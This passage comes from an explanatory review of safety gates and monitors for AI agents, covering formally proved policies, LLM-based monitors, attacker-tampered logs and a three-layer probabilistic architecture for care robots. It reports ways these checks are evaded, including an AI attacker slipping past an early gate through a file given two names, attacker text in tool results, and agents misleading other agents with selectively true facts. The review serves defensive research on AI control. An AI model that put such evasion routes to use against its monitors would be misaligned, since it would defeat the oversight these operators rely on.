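Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a proof checker, to prove seven properties of their policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network. In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, the system blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given the same policy in writing, Auto Mode caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%.

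The comparison somewhat favours Tether, because its developers refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks and because the attacks within its scope are the ones it can trace. Of the other runs the developers could replay, 28% on one benchmark and 22% on the other required someone to understand the content, for instance to notice malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Many others used databases or background processes, which the system can block but not yet follow in detail.

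The proof covers the simple actions, so it also depends on correctly translating what the computer did into those actions. An AI attacker succeeded in 40% of its attempts to get past an early version, partly because the translation missed a way of giving one file two names. After two rounds of fixes, no attempts succeeded, which is good evidence that the translation is correct but doesn't prove it.

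### Facts the gate has to trust

A gate can be exact if it knows every relevant fact, but some facts come from unreliable sources. *ActGov* (2026) allows an action only if it is within the minimum permissions for the task and breaks no rule, but it uses a language model to work out some of the facts, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email. If the model gets this wrong, the gate can make the wrong decision even when its rules are right.

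Attackers may also tamper with the record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules about past events depend on a log that can include text an attacker wrote. *NOMOS* reduces this risk by taking facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. A tool result can still contain a web page written by an attacker, so the gate must distinguish the trustworthy parts of the result from the rest.

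When a rule depends entirely on a fallible judge, strict blocking reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Ray ran a small agent through 949 test episodes, with and without gates based on language models. The stricter gate reduced the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls, and the attack success rate was 3.2%.

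Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. In a paired test of 389 cases, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. An operator therefore can't work out a gate's effect from recordings of an agent that ran without one.

### Dividing the guarantee between layers

A household robot or a shopping agent has to satisfy rules about permissions, circumstances and physical movement at once. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer for each kind of rule. Each layer has a contract to provide its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next.

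Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest:

- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours, or asks for clarification.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot is in conditions for which engineers have certified it. If a clinical procedure is under way in one room, it removes that room from the plan.
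- The functional layer controls movement, partly with control barrier functions. It limits the force of the robot's arm and makes the robot wait when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer also has a fallback for when it can't find an acceptable action. The functional layer's last resort is to bring the robot to a safe stop. Stopping is reasonable in a corridor, but a car on a motorway would need a different fallback.

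Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed, because the information for each check arrives at a different time. They count a single component that runs the checks in sequence as three layers, so the claim is partly a matter of definition. Their stronger argument is that separate layers are easier to test and audit.

Let $U$, $O$ and $F$ be the events that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. The chain rule of probability gives

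$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U)\;P(O \mid U)\;P(F \mid U, O)$$

With the paper's illustrative figures, this is

$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$$

so about one task in seven would fail. The formula doesn't require the layers to fail independently, because the second and third factors already take the earlier layers into account. The result can never exceed the smallest factor, so a very good user layer can't make up for a poor operational one.

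Someone who knows only each layer's overall success rate can add up the failure rates. With success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the failure rates add up to 23%, so the system is safe at least 77% of the time. The paper also gives a tighter lower bound of 0.830, but its formula produces an upper bound, and 0.830 exceeds the 0.826 that the paper calculates exactly from the same inputs. The chain rule is also exact, so its result of 0.857 and the 0.826 cannot both be right for the same robot, and the illustrative inputs must be inconsistent.

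### What nobody can yet estimate

The main difficulty is replacing the illustrative figures with measured ones. Standard statistical bounds assume independent data, but each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can also make them all fail together. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer's certificate on a model of the robot's physics that shares nothing with the language model.

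The probabilities can also become outdated, so somebody has to estimate them again when the operator updates the language model or the robot moves to a building unlike the one in the tests. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires a measure of how far one behaviour is from another. Such measures exist for speeds and distances but not for the meaning of a plan written in ordinary language.

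Their proposal covers only one agent at a time. The user layer checks whether a person authorised the plan, but another agent can mislead the robot without giving it a forbidden instruction, for example by selectively reporting true facts. Bensalem and colleagues propose a further layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person. The calculation would also have to include the risk that agents sharing a model or other infrastructure fail together.
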